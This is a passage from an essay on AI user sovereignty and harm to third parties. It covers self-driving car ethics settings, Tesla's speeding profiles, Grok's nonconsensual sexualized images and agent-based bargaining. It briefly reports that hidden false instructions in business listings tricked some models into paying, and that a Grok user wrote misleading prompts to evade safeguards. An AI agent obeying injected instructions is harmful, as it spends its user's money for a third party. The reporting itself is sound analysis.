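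Participants were much less willing to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimized deaths was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs. In a separate survey, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for others to have, and 33 as a car to buy themselves.

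Respondents' average support for legally requiring the sacrifice also stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even where it would save ten lives. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could therefore lead to more deaths than it prevents, by delaying cars that would prevent many ordinary crashes. This is plausible because unavoidable dilemmas would make up a tiny share of accidents.

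These answers are weak evidence about real purchases. Participants earned 25 cents for considering a car that nobody could yet buy, and the scenarios stated exactly who would die. Bonnefon and colleagues say that the sample was not necessarily representative and that attitudes at the start of a public debate may not last. The surveys also asked people to picture themselves in the car, and someone who instead pictured her daughter on a crosswalk might feel differently about regulation.

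The survey results still matter for legitimacy, because Gogoll and Müller's argument shows that drivers have a reason to accept a mandatory setting, not that they have accepted one. If the rule's authority came only from drivers' consent, the surveys would count heavily against the rule. Protecting people outside the car is a better reason for the state to act, since Ruth has no right to put them in extra danger, whether or not she agrees to stop.

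A legislature that mandates a setting also has to decide what impartiality means, and people can again reasonably disagree about that. Suppose a car can hold its course, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. Minimizing expected deaths favors holding course (0.9 against 1.8). A rule based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of prioritizing the worst-off person favors swerving, because nobody then faces a risk above 60%. Contissa and colleagues find swerving counterintuitive, since someone equally likely to be any of the four people would have a 45% chance of dying instead of 22.5%. It would be hard to apply both rules on the same roads, so a legislature would have to impose one of them on people who prefer the other.

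### Three defenses of choice

Insurance could make drivers pay for the danger their settings create. Contissa and colleagues expect egoistic settings to bring higher premiums or more limited cover. In the example, if a death costs an insurer $5 million, Ruth's egoistic setting should add about $3,000 to her premiums over the life of the car. Most people would probably decline to pay that much to remove a 2 in 10,000 risk to themselves.

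Charging drivers more for riskier settings preserves their choice and discourages much of the harm, but it works only if insurers know which setting each driver uses and victims can collect compensation. It also lets someone rich enough not to notice $3,000 buy the right to endanger Carl. Carl hasn't agreed to this, and if he dies, the compensation goes to his heirs.

Drivers may also owe more to their passengers than to strangers. A father has duties to a daughter in the back seat that he does not have to a cyclist, and in many moral traditions it would be strange for him to weigh the two equally. Contissa and colleagues suggest that the egoistic setting could cover a passenger's family as well. But a special duty to one's own child rarely includes a right to move danger onto someone else's child. A father may spend his savings on medicine for his daughter but may not take it from another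 child. If children deserve extra protection in a crash, the law could require every car to protect all children this way, including those on the sidewalk.

Other critics doubt that these settings should exist at all. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* considers personal settings, a mandatory setting and no setting, and defends the last. The carmaker Daimler took a similar position when a report suggested that its cars would put occupants first. According to Autohub, a German car site, the company said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh human lives against each other, and that its engineers concentrate on avoiding such dilemmas.

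A car that brakes early will save more people than one with elaborate rules about whom to sacrifice. But a car isn't neutral just because its driver can't choose how it treats other people. Always braking in its lane still distributes risk among people, as does passing cyclists closely or driving at 45 km/h on a residential street. These decisions arise on every trip, and some drivers can already influence them.

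### Mad Max and the speed limit

Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold in the United States as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver watches the road. On October 16, 2025, Tesla reintroduced a driving profile called "Mad Max". According to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025), Tesla said in its release notes that the profile would drive faster and change lanes more often than the next profile down, and that "the more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed." Within a day, drivers had posted videos of cars going more than 15 mph over the limit. One driver reported going 65 mph in a 35 mph zone while the car displayed a warning about its own speed.

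Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator, had asked Tesla for information about the mode and said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws.

NHTSA had opened a wider investigation that month. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million cars and cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, mostly involving red lights and driving into opposing lanes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent in December, contained detailed questions about the same kinds of violation but did not mention speeding or driving profiles. In March 2026 the agency gave Tesla until April 13 to supply part of its answers, and Electrek reported that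 the investigation was one of three into the system. Although NHTSA had asked about Mad Max, its formal questions were more about software mistakes than about the aggressive style that Tesla let drivers select.

NHTSA treats choosing a profile much like pressing the accelerator. This fits the idea that people should answer for their choices, but Tesla's drivers have less control than the comparison implies. Earlier versions let them set a maximum speed, but Tesla replaced that setting with five profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", that control both speed and driving style. *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in August 2026 Tesla's head of AI called the old setting an "anti pattern", a programmers' term for a bad solution to a common problem. He said Tesla was working to fit the system to drivers' personal preferences instead.

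Owners complained that software updates changed what the profiles did. Some found the standard profile too fast, while others found that the Mad Max profile sometimes drove below the limit. Owners still have to pay any speeding fines. Tesla has replaced a deliberate choice with profiles that bundle speed and lane changes together, and it hopes to replace those profiles with a system that infers what each driver wants. A cautious driver who wants brisk lane changes but a strict speed limit can no longer set that limit, which would have protected other people.

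European regulators have pressed Tesla harder. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported in September 2026 on tests around Brussels by a Belgian road-safety group. The system exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested and tried to pass cyclists illegally. The next month, Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) notes that the American name stayed the same.

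枫叶群舞Puzza (2026) writes in *特斯拉完全自动驾驶名称被收回*, a short post on the Chinese portal Sina, that a November 4 update cut the maximum margin over the speed limit in Tesla's Full Self-Driving system from 50% to 10%, and links the change to approval in the European Union. If so, the car's maximum speed in a 30 km/h zone fell from 45 km/h to 33 km/h. A car carries nearly twice as much energy into a collision at 45 km/h as at 33 km/h.

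Some drivers would defend letting the car exceed the speed limit by a generous margin, since human drivers speed too. A car that holds strictly to the limit can frustrate everyone behind it, and its owner may switch the system off. These are fair reasons to give every car the same margin, set by someone accountable to pedestrians as well as drivers, but not to let the most impatient drivers choose a larger one.

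A robotaxi has no driver to hold responsible. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are involved and lists no crashes. If the allegation is true, Tesla cannot blame a driver for failing to slow down, because an automated system drives these cars.

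### From cars to assistants

Language assistants can create the same dilemma when they deal with other people for their users. Suppose 200 people apply for an apartment, each with a letter written by an assistant. An applicant gains if her assistant exaggerates how steady her income is. But if every assistant does so, the landlord stops believing the letters and asks everyone for a larger deposit. All the applicants would then be better off if no assistant exaggerated. Users therefore have a reason of their own to accept a rule that assistants be honest with third parties, which they lack for a rule that protects a provider's reputation.

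The surveys of car buyers also suggest caution about asking the public what assistants should do. OpenAI's participants disapproved of an AI that would help a manager avoid hiring women, but they were judging someone else's request. People who want everyone to have fair assistants may still choose one that favors them. Neither surveys nor sales figures can establish which of these preferences should count, but surveys are the better guide when other people would be harmed.

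The comparison has limits. A regulator can state a speed margin as a percentage but has no similar number for how one-sided a letter may be. A pedestrian also cannot ignore a car the way a landlord can ignore a letter, though some AI output, such as a sexualized image of a real person, leaves its victim just as little choice. Most drivers are sometimes pedestrians, so the protection they get from a rule that favors pedestrians makes up for what they give up as drivers. Landlords seldom become tenants, so a rule that made every assistant gentler in rent disputes might simply favor one side.

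Much of what people ask assistants for doesn't affect others the way a car's settings affect other drivers. If one student's assistant puts family first when she asks about the accounting job, the other student can still get good advice from an assistant that puts music first. The argument for a mandatory setting therefore gives neither student a reason to give up her choice.

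## Grok's image tool and harm to people who never chose it

A user of an AI image tool can harm a specific person of their choosing, whereas the settings of a self-driving car endanger strangers nobody can identify in advance. In late December 2025, many users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis, transparent clothing or sexual poses. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. A user could reply to someone's photo with a short request, and Grok's account would post the altered picture publicly.

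Most of the people in the pictures were women and girls. KQED describes some of the people now suing xAI. A woman in Ohio says Grok posted at least six altered images of her within two days of her sharing a photo. A man in New Jersey found two altered versions of a shirtless photo the day after he posted it. Another plaintiff, who may never have used X, learned in February 2026 that police had arrested her father. She alleges that he used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a minor.

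The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample and estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, or about 11,400 an hour, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. A separate count over 24 hours in early January found 6,700 sexualized images an hour. The two counts cover different periods and may define "sexualized" differently, so the total is uncertain, but it is very large by either count.

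Neither figure gives the number of victims, because some images may show consenting or invented people and one person can appear in thousands. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats 23,000 as the minimum number of images of child sexual abuse. The estimate doesn't support a firm minimum, because it depends on how old the people in the images look.

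### What xAI changed

Musk at first treated the trend as a joke. He had Grok put his own face on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect", according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). After the press reported that users were doing the same to children, he warned that those users would "suffer consequences". xAI then restricted the tool in stages.

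| Date in 2026 | What xAI changed | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Grok's account on X stopped posting generated images for people who did not pay | Anyone could use X's "Edit image" button, or Grok's own website and app |
| January 14 | xAI announced that X users could no longer put real people into revealing clothing | Verified X users could still do it, as could people on Grok's website and app |
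| By March 19 | Only paying subscribers could make images on Grok's website and app | Subscribers kept the tool |

In June, Grok was still hosting sexualized fakes of famous women.

Charging for the tool probably discourages casual misuse, and a credit card makes a subscriber easier for police to trace. But paying xAI gives a user no authority over the woman in the photograph, just as paying a higher insurance premium does not give a driver the right to endanger pedestrians.

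### Consent and the Own affair premise

Grok's image tool is a counterexample to the premise that an assistant's conduct mainly concerns its user. If a man has Grok undress a colleague in a photo, he gets a moment's amusement, but she may lose her standing at work or her sense of safety, and he cannot consent to that on her behalf.

The premise fails because the person pictured has not consented, not because the picture is sexual. An adult who alters a photograph of herself, or makes an erotic picture of an invented adult, affects other people very little. The European Union also made consent the test when it amended its AI Act in 2026. The law now bans AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). A legislature can adopt this rule without deciding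 whether erotica is good for people, so the rule stays neutral between ways of life. Children cannot consent, and the EU bans sexual images of them whatever anyone has agreed to, except where national law allows a defense for purposes such as medicine.

A picture that nobody else ever sees is harder to judge. Suppose a man makes a realistic sexual image of his colleague and keeps it on his phone. The image could leak or be traded in a chat group, a risk she never agreed to, so it differs from a private daydream, though he might say they are the same. If he deletes the image within the hour, that risk almost disappears, and her remaining complaint is that he used her likeness in a way she would never have allowed. I think that complaint is weaker but not empty, and people could reasonably disagree about it. The EU requires consent to the making of the image, so its ban applies whether or not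 anyone shares it.

### The user as the only culprit

On one view, only the user is to blame for harmful images, just as a voyeur is to blame for his photos and the camera company is not. xAI takes this position. Its terms of use forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons", and in July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) describes the case as one of the first that an AI company has brought against a user over explicit material. xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and says the man wrote misleading prompts to get around its safeguards. It wants him to cover the cost of lawsuits that his victims bring against xAI.

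Much of this view is right. If the man did what is alleged, he chose to do it, and blaming the software could understate his responsibility. People could fake nude photographs long before chatbots existed. If toolmakers had to pay for every misuse, they would sell cruder tools to everyone. xAI says that in 2026 it has suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests.

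A knife maker loses control of the knife when it leaves the shop, but xAI receives each photograph and request and makes the picture on its own computers. On X, it also published the picture from Grok's account. xAI is more like a photo studio. If a customer brings in a snapshot of his neighbor and asks the retoucher to remove her clothes, the retoucher can refuse, and a studio that does the work shares the blame.

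The tool's speed and scale remove the effort that used to limit this kind of abuse. One lawsuit alleges that a man used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images of his stepdaughter from a photo of her at age 11. It also alleges that he picked Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. This is a problem for the version of user sovereignty that relies on choice among rival products, because a person who wants to harm someone can choose the provider with the weakest limits.

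Anonymity makes it hard to hold users responsible. A victim has to find out that an image exists and then who made it, and often only the provider has the records. According to the same lawsuit, xAI reported the stepfather's original photo but did not respond when police asked for the generated images and information that would have helped identify him. If so, xAI wants users to bear the responsibility but did not give police the evidence it had against one. Going to court also carries risks for victims. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California let a group of women sue xAI under pseudonyms because their fear of retaliation was reasonable.

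A court can award a victim money, but it can't find every copy of a picture or make people forget it. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over sexualized images of her. She said she felt humiliated and that the "nightmare" would not end while Grok kept making them, according to NewsNation's *Mother of Elon Musk’s child sues his AI company*. xAI countersued the same day, arguing that its user agreement required her to sue in Texas.

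Responsibility can also be shared. If an arsonist sets fire to a nightclub whose owner has chained the exits shut, the arsonist is guilty of the fire, but the owner is still responsible for the people who could not get out. The owner's guilt depends on whether he could have foreseen the danger, and the same test applies to xAI. Users were already using Grok to undress women in images in May 2025, and xAI released a "Spicy" mode for explicit images and video that August. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of the year.

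xAI's best reply is that a determined user can defeat even good safeguards, and the more effort he puts in, the more of the blame is his. That may turn out to be true of the man in South Carolina. It does not excuse the public trend on X, where a short request was enough.

### Harm, offense and the Minnesota ban

Mill's harm principle allows limits on these images because they injure interests that a particular person has a right to have protected. It is harder to stop people from applying the word "harm" to everything they dislike.

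The American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished harm from offense in *Harm to Others* (1984) and *Offense to Others* (1985). Harm wrongfully sets back a person's interests, such as her health, reputation or privacy. Offense causes an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust or embarrassment, which usually passes. Feinberg thought the law could sometimes restrict serious offense, but only after weighing the value of the conduct against how intense and lasting the offense is and how easily people can avoid it.

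A woman is harmed when her coworkers pass around a realistic nude of her, even if it doesn't upset her, because they may treat her differently from then on. A coworker who hates the idea of AI erotica about invented adults is merely offended, and he can avoid looking at it. A senator may feel humiliated when a cartoonist draws him as a baby in a diaper, but he has no right to the public's admiration.

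Canadian legislators had to draw this line in the spring of 2026. They extended a bill on sexual deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) to cover "nearly nude" images, but rejected a proposal to add sexualized or humiliating contexts, such as showing someone covered in blood or bruises. This leaves some victims unprotected, since a picture of a woman covered in bruises can be a threat. But a ban on humiliating images could also have covered the senator's cartoon.

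American courts are considering the same problem. In May 2026 Minnesota banned apps and websites that let users make sexualized images of people without their consent, by 197 votes to 1. xAI sued days before the ban took effect on August 1. According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026), the company argued that the law was broad enough to cover pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear. The federal Justice Department sided with xAI. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is unsympathetic to Musk and to nudifying apps, but it also finds the law too loosely drafted.

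Minnesota replied that xAI had effectively conceded that much of the law was constitutional, and had not shown that the law's constitutionally doubtful applications outweighed the rest. On September 4, a federal judge refused to block the law, without deciding whether it violates the First Amendment. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that xAI had by then changed Grok in the state. A federal appeals court has since put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

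xAI's objection is a reasonable complaint about drafting, but it does not show that users have a right to make these images, which xAI's own terms forbid. The man in New Jersey had posted a shirtless photo himself and still objected to what Grok's users did with it. Legislators therefore can't define the harm by how much skin a picture shows. The near-unanimous vote also suggests that people disagree very little about the central case, so a bound on it hardly imposes one side's values on the other.

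Musk has accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship". His worry has some basis, because a regulator that polices intimate images may also police speech. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is investigating X over Grok's images, and in May 2026 it accepted commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist content, according to Digital Policy Alert. People disagree much more about what counts as hateful than about whether a stranger may create undressed images of them.

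One safeguard is to ask whether the complaint would disappear if the person in the picture had agreed to it. It usually would for an intimate image, but no single person's agreement would resolve a complaint about an offensive opinion on a religion. This test is not enough by itself, because the senator could also have agreed to the cartoon of him, so the law has to limit the test to intimate images. With that limit, the restriction would be hard to extend to unpopular opinions.

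### The model, the platform or the law on users

Governments have tried setting limits in three places. One is a law on users, which punishes the person who asked for the image and leaves everyone else free to use the tool. Britain announced in January 2026 that it would bring into force a law against creating such images with AI, and by mid-month Irish police were investigating about 200 reports. These laws give the accused a hearing, but they usually apply after the harm is done, and they depend on finding the culprit.

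Restrictions on a platform limit how far an image spreads. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that new rules in the United States and Britain require platforms to remove fake intimate images within 48 hours. These rules would help many victims, but at the rate the Center estimated, Grok would have made over half a million more sexualized images in that time.

Platform rules also don't cover images that people make in private. They would not have helped the woman whose father allegedly used Grok, because he did not share the images on X. In February 2026 Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, but it can still act against X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that it narrowed the case to illegal content in October and has made no findings on X's compliance. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or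 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission opened its own investigation of X in January, under a law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The investigation was still unresolved in early December. Platforms carry out these assessments themselves, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

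Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to sexual deepfakes. Only eight had manipulated images live on a site. Others appeared in old search records, or on pages that set a politician's portrait beside a link to a nudifying app. The figure of 50 therefore reflects demand for the images as well as actual images. Most of the harm they found was on small sites, many of them offshore, but the EU's strictest platform duties apply only to the largest services.

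A bound in the model can prevent the image from being made, before a victim has to report it. The EU's ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, works this way. It applies to systems built to make such images. Radel-Cormann notes that it also covers systems whose design makes such images a foreseeable result, and systems that lack adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse. A general-purpose tool like Grok can therefore break the law even if its terms forbid the images. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The bound also has a better claim to authority than a provider's private policy, because public institutions adopted it and anyone can read it.

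Nine of the ten most popular nudifying sites were still available in the EU the day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too early to judge the ban, but no such rule will easily reach people who run models on their own computers. A photograph also doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed to the edit, so a cautious provider may refuse every such request, including a woman's request to edit her own picture. Her loss is real but small compared with the harm to a woman whose picture is edited without her consent.

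Several Asian governments blocked the whole service instead. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia and the Philippines followed within a week. All three restored it by February 1, the last two after the company promised or added safeguards. Japan asked for improvements, but its AI law has no penalties. The blocks got a response within weeks, while the British and European investigations have gone on for more than ten months. But the blocks also took Grok away from everyone using it for homework or recipes.

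Who should enforce a limit depends partly on how much people disagree about it. A model's refusal takes effect before anyone can offer a defense, so it suits a narrow harm that nearly everyone recognizes, such as a realistic nude of an identifiable person who has not consented. Platforms should still have to remove the images that get through, and the police still need to find the people who made them. Courts should decide on the senator's cartoon, because the cartoonist can defend it there.

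## Personal agents that bargain over conflicts between users

Nobody asked the people in the Grok pictures for their consent. In most everyday conflicts, nobody asks the people affected either, because asking takes too long. A trucking company can't call every household on a street to find out who minds diesel fumes. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that AI agents could ask for consent and pay the people who give it. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

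His proposal is the most ambitious attempt to reconcile user sovereignty with the interests of third parties. A user has no authority over other people's affairs, but if those people also had agents, they could consent, refuse or name a price through them.

### How the agents would settle a conflict

Krier imagines that each person has an agent that learns their preferences in detail, such as tolerating loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. If someone has a child with asthma, their agent sets a high price for diesel trucks to use their street. A delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, and the company either pays or takes the detour. If a neighbor in labor needs the fastest route to the hospital, everyone's agents lower their prices to let her through. Willingness to pay decides commercial matters like these, but Krier would give each person an equal vote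 on community values. Current training methods fit some people much better than others, so some agents would bargain for the wrong things.

Krier compares the limits on an agent to nested Russian dolls. The outermost is the law, which forbids an agent to help with fraud or violence and holds people to the contracts their agents sign. Each provider sets its own terms within the law, and users who dislike them can switch to a competitor. The user has "immense freedom" to tune the agent within those terms. Kirk and colleagues proposed similar tiers in 2024, but their scheme let a user decide for herself about any harm that neither the law nor her provider forbade. Krier's scheme would require her agent to negotiate with the people affected.

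### Irene's drums

The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that private bargains can settle many conflicts without regulation. If the law is clear about who has which right, and bargaining costs nothing, people will keep making deals until they reach what economists call an efficient outcome, where no further deal could help one of them without hurting another.

Suppose Irene plays the drums at home in the evening, and Hal, who lives next door, gets up at four for work. Playing at home is worth $60 a month to Irene, because a rehearsal room would cost her that much. Quiet is worth $100 a month to Hal. If the law lets Irene play, Hal can pay her to stop, and any payment between $60 and $100 a month leaves them both better off, by $20 each if he pays $80.

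If the law instead gives Hal a right to quiet, Irene would pay up to $60 to play, but Hal would want at least $100. They make no deal, and Hal gets his quiet, as he does under the other law.

But the deal creates only $40 of value a month. If arranging and policing it costs Hal and Irene $50 in time and awkwardness, they won't bother, and Irene will keep playing although Hal loses more than she gains. If agents cut that cost to $1, the deal goes through. A legislature could also have stopped the noise by siding with Hal, but it would have to know that he minds the noise more than Irene minds stopping, and the reverse may be true of other neighbors. Krier, following Hayek, thinks no official can know such things about millions of households.

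Agents may not remove every cost of bargaining. *Coasean Keep-away*, by Barry, Hatfield and Kominers, shows that bargaining can be expensive even between a few parties who can talk freely.

### Starting rights and wealth

The tidy result also depends on Hal's having money. The table shows what happens if he has less. Irene's figure stays at $60.

| Hal's situation | The law lets Irene play | The law gives Hal quiet |
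|---|---|---|
| Comfortable: would pay $100 for quiet, or sell it for $100 | Hal pays about $80: quiet | No deal: quiet |
| Poor: would pay $40, or sell for $70 | No deal: drums | No deal: quiet |
| Behind on rent: would pay $20, or sell for $50 | No deal: drums | Irene pays about $55: drums |

In the last row the noise bothers Hal as much as ever, but he accepts money to put up with it because his rent is due. Every result in the table is efficient, since no further deal would suit both neighbors. A legislature therefore can't use efficiency to decide which column to choose, or whether Hal should lose sleep because he is poor. Even when he isn't short of money, the choice of law is worth $960 a year to him.

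Krier accepts this. He gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash, and he calls the starting rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics, which he hopes agents will improve. This is a large concession, because users' agents would be trading rights that a public authority had assigned, and people can reasonably disagree about whether someone has the right to drum in the evening or the neighbors have the right to sleep undisturbed.

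Equal votes would stop Hal's poverty from counting against him, but one side would still lose, and someone would have to decide which conflicts go to a vote. Krier's essay shows how hard that decision is. He lists neighborhood character as a matter for equal votes, but then describes a developer who gets permission for an ugly building by paying every homeowner.

### More than two neighbors

Suppose 100 households would each pay up to $5 a month to keep trucks off their street, and the trucking company would take a detour for $300 a month. The detour is worth $500 a month to the households, so both sides would gain from a deal. But one household's $5 will rarely determine whether the deal happens, so an agent loyal to its user will offer nothing and let the others pay. If most agents do this, the trucks keep coming. This is the free-rider problem, a larger version of the prisoner's dilemma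 that leads drivers to choose selfish car settings. Faster negotiation doesn't solve it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which models firms that automate more than is good for them as a group, concludes that they could not sustain an agreement to hold back "even with costless negotiation".

Some evidence suggests that agents help anyway. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which groups had to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. They succeeded more often when artificial delegates played for them. But the gains were very unequal, which may explain why most participants said they would rather play for themselves.

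Giving the households a right to clean air replaces the free-rider problem with a holdout problem, because the company now needs everyone's agreement and any household can demand a very high price for it. Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment she would accept, software combines the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone receives the same price. He argues that overstating a figure can only make the deal fail.

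That holds for most members but not for the one whose figure sets the price. Suppose nine homeowners would accept $5,000 each from a developer and the tenth wants $20,000. The lowest common price that satisfies all ten is $20,000 each. If the developer would pay $300,000 in total, the tenth owner can claim to want $30,000 and get it. He risks losing the deal, since he doesn't know the developer's limit, but the risk may be worth taking. Better rules could reduce the problem but probably not eliminate it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) notes that when bargainers have private information, no rules can both secure every worthwhile deal and make honesty each party's best policy.

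Krier would also charge people a percentage of whatever price they claim, to discourage exaggeration. But a widow who says she would not leave her house for $10 million may be telling the truth, and a 1% fee would cost her $100,000 a year to stay.

In groups of three or more, bargaining may also never settle. For example, any two of Ann, Bill and Cora may be able to divide $12 between them. If Ann and Bill agree on $6 each, Cora can offer Bill $7 and keep $5, and then Ann can offer Cora more than $5. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes this as endless "recontracting" and reports that such examples did not change Coase's views. He was probably right not to worry much. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had people play this game for points with a two-minute limit. Groups reached thousands of agreements, more than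 half of which included all three players.

### Threats and things people will not sell

Irene could also buy a louder drum kit just so that Hal will pay her not to use it. Easier bargaining makes such threats easier too, because her agent could send the same offer to every house within earshot. Krier leaves violent and catastrophic threats to the state, and says that someone planning to release a pathogen is not a person to bargain with. A lawful nuisance that someone creates for profit is harder to deal with. Lawmakers could ban it, but a court would then have to decide whether Irene wants to play the drums or only wants to be paid to stop.

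Some people will not name a price. A woman does not want offers for permission to digitally undress her in a photograph, and if her agent had to keep declining them, its log would be a record of harassment. A family that keeps the Sabbath may find it insulting to be asked what their quiet is worth. A bargaining system can treat these refusals as very high prices, but then Krier's fee on high prices would charge people for their convictions. It would be better to put such things outside the market by law, which the outermost layer of his proposal allows. Legislators would still have to decide which convictions qualify.

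### What happened when agents traded

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. After that, nobody could intervene. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

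Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, and did not reveal until the end which one was real or how they differed. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of the stronger Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

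The people with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Krier expects competition to keep agents loyal because users will quickly identify and abandon bad ones. Haiku was weaker rather than disloyal, but a user who doesn't notice a $27 loss on a bicycle would probably miss disloyalty too.

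Users' instructions made less difference than which model represented them. Some people told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. The sample was small and the traders were colleagues, so hard bargaining may work better among strangers. Still, choosing how her agent bargains helps a user less if the outcome depends mainly on which model she can afford.

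Other experiments had mixed results. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that larger models bargained better, but mostly as sellers. Against one weak seller, the best and worst buyers won price cuts that differed by only 2.6%. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply chains and found that a more capable buyer did not necessarily win more for its side, because capable models tended toward balanced splits. Such splits are good for the other party, but a user who wanted a tough negotiator would have an agent with a preference for fairness that she never chose.

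Krier answers the worry about inequality by pointing out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. He also suggests public vouchers for agents, which would help people who have none, or a basic allowance of computing power for everyone. The phone comparison is weaker, because a phone works equally well whatever phone the other person has, while an agent's bargaining results depend on the agent it faces. A cheap agent released next year may beat today's best agent but still lose to the best one available then. A marketplace could avoid this problem by giving both sides the same model, as Anthropic did in the run that counted.

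Equally capable agents can still reach unequal bargains. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had six models play a board game against copies of themselves. On some boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. Software-enforced contracts about specific moves raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. This supports Krier's emphasis on enforcement. But when contracts let a player hand over up to 20 points, a stronger player who said "take it or leave it" came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Hal would face the same disadvantage when his rent is due, however good his agent is.

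*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, found other problems in larger markets. It simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with an agent. Some models came close to the best possible result when the customers' agents started with the three best matches. When the agents had to search for themselves, going from 3 search results to 100 cut customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models also favored the first offer they received, accepting it 60 to 100% of the time. Businesses that hid false instructions in their descriptions could trick some models, including GPT-4o, into paying them, but this almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

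Today's models are much stronger and may have lost some of these habits. But Krier's agents would have to weigh offers from thousands of strangers, and a preference for the first offer would reward whoever replied fastest.

### Dots, Muse and the people they deal with

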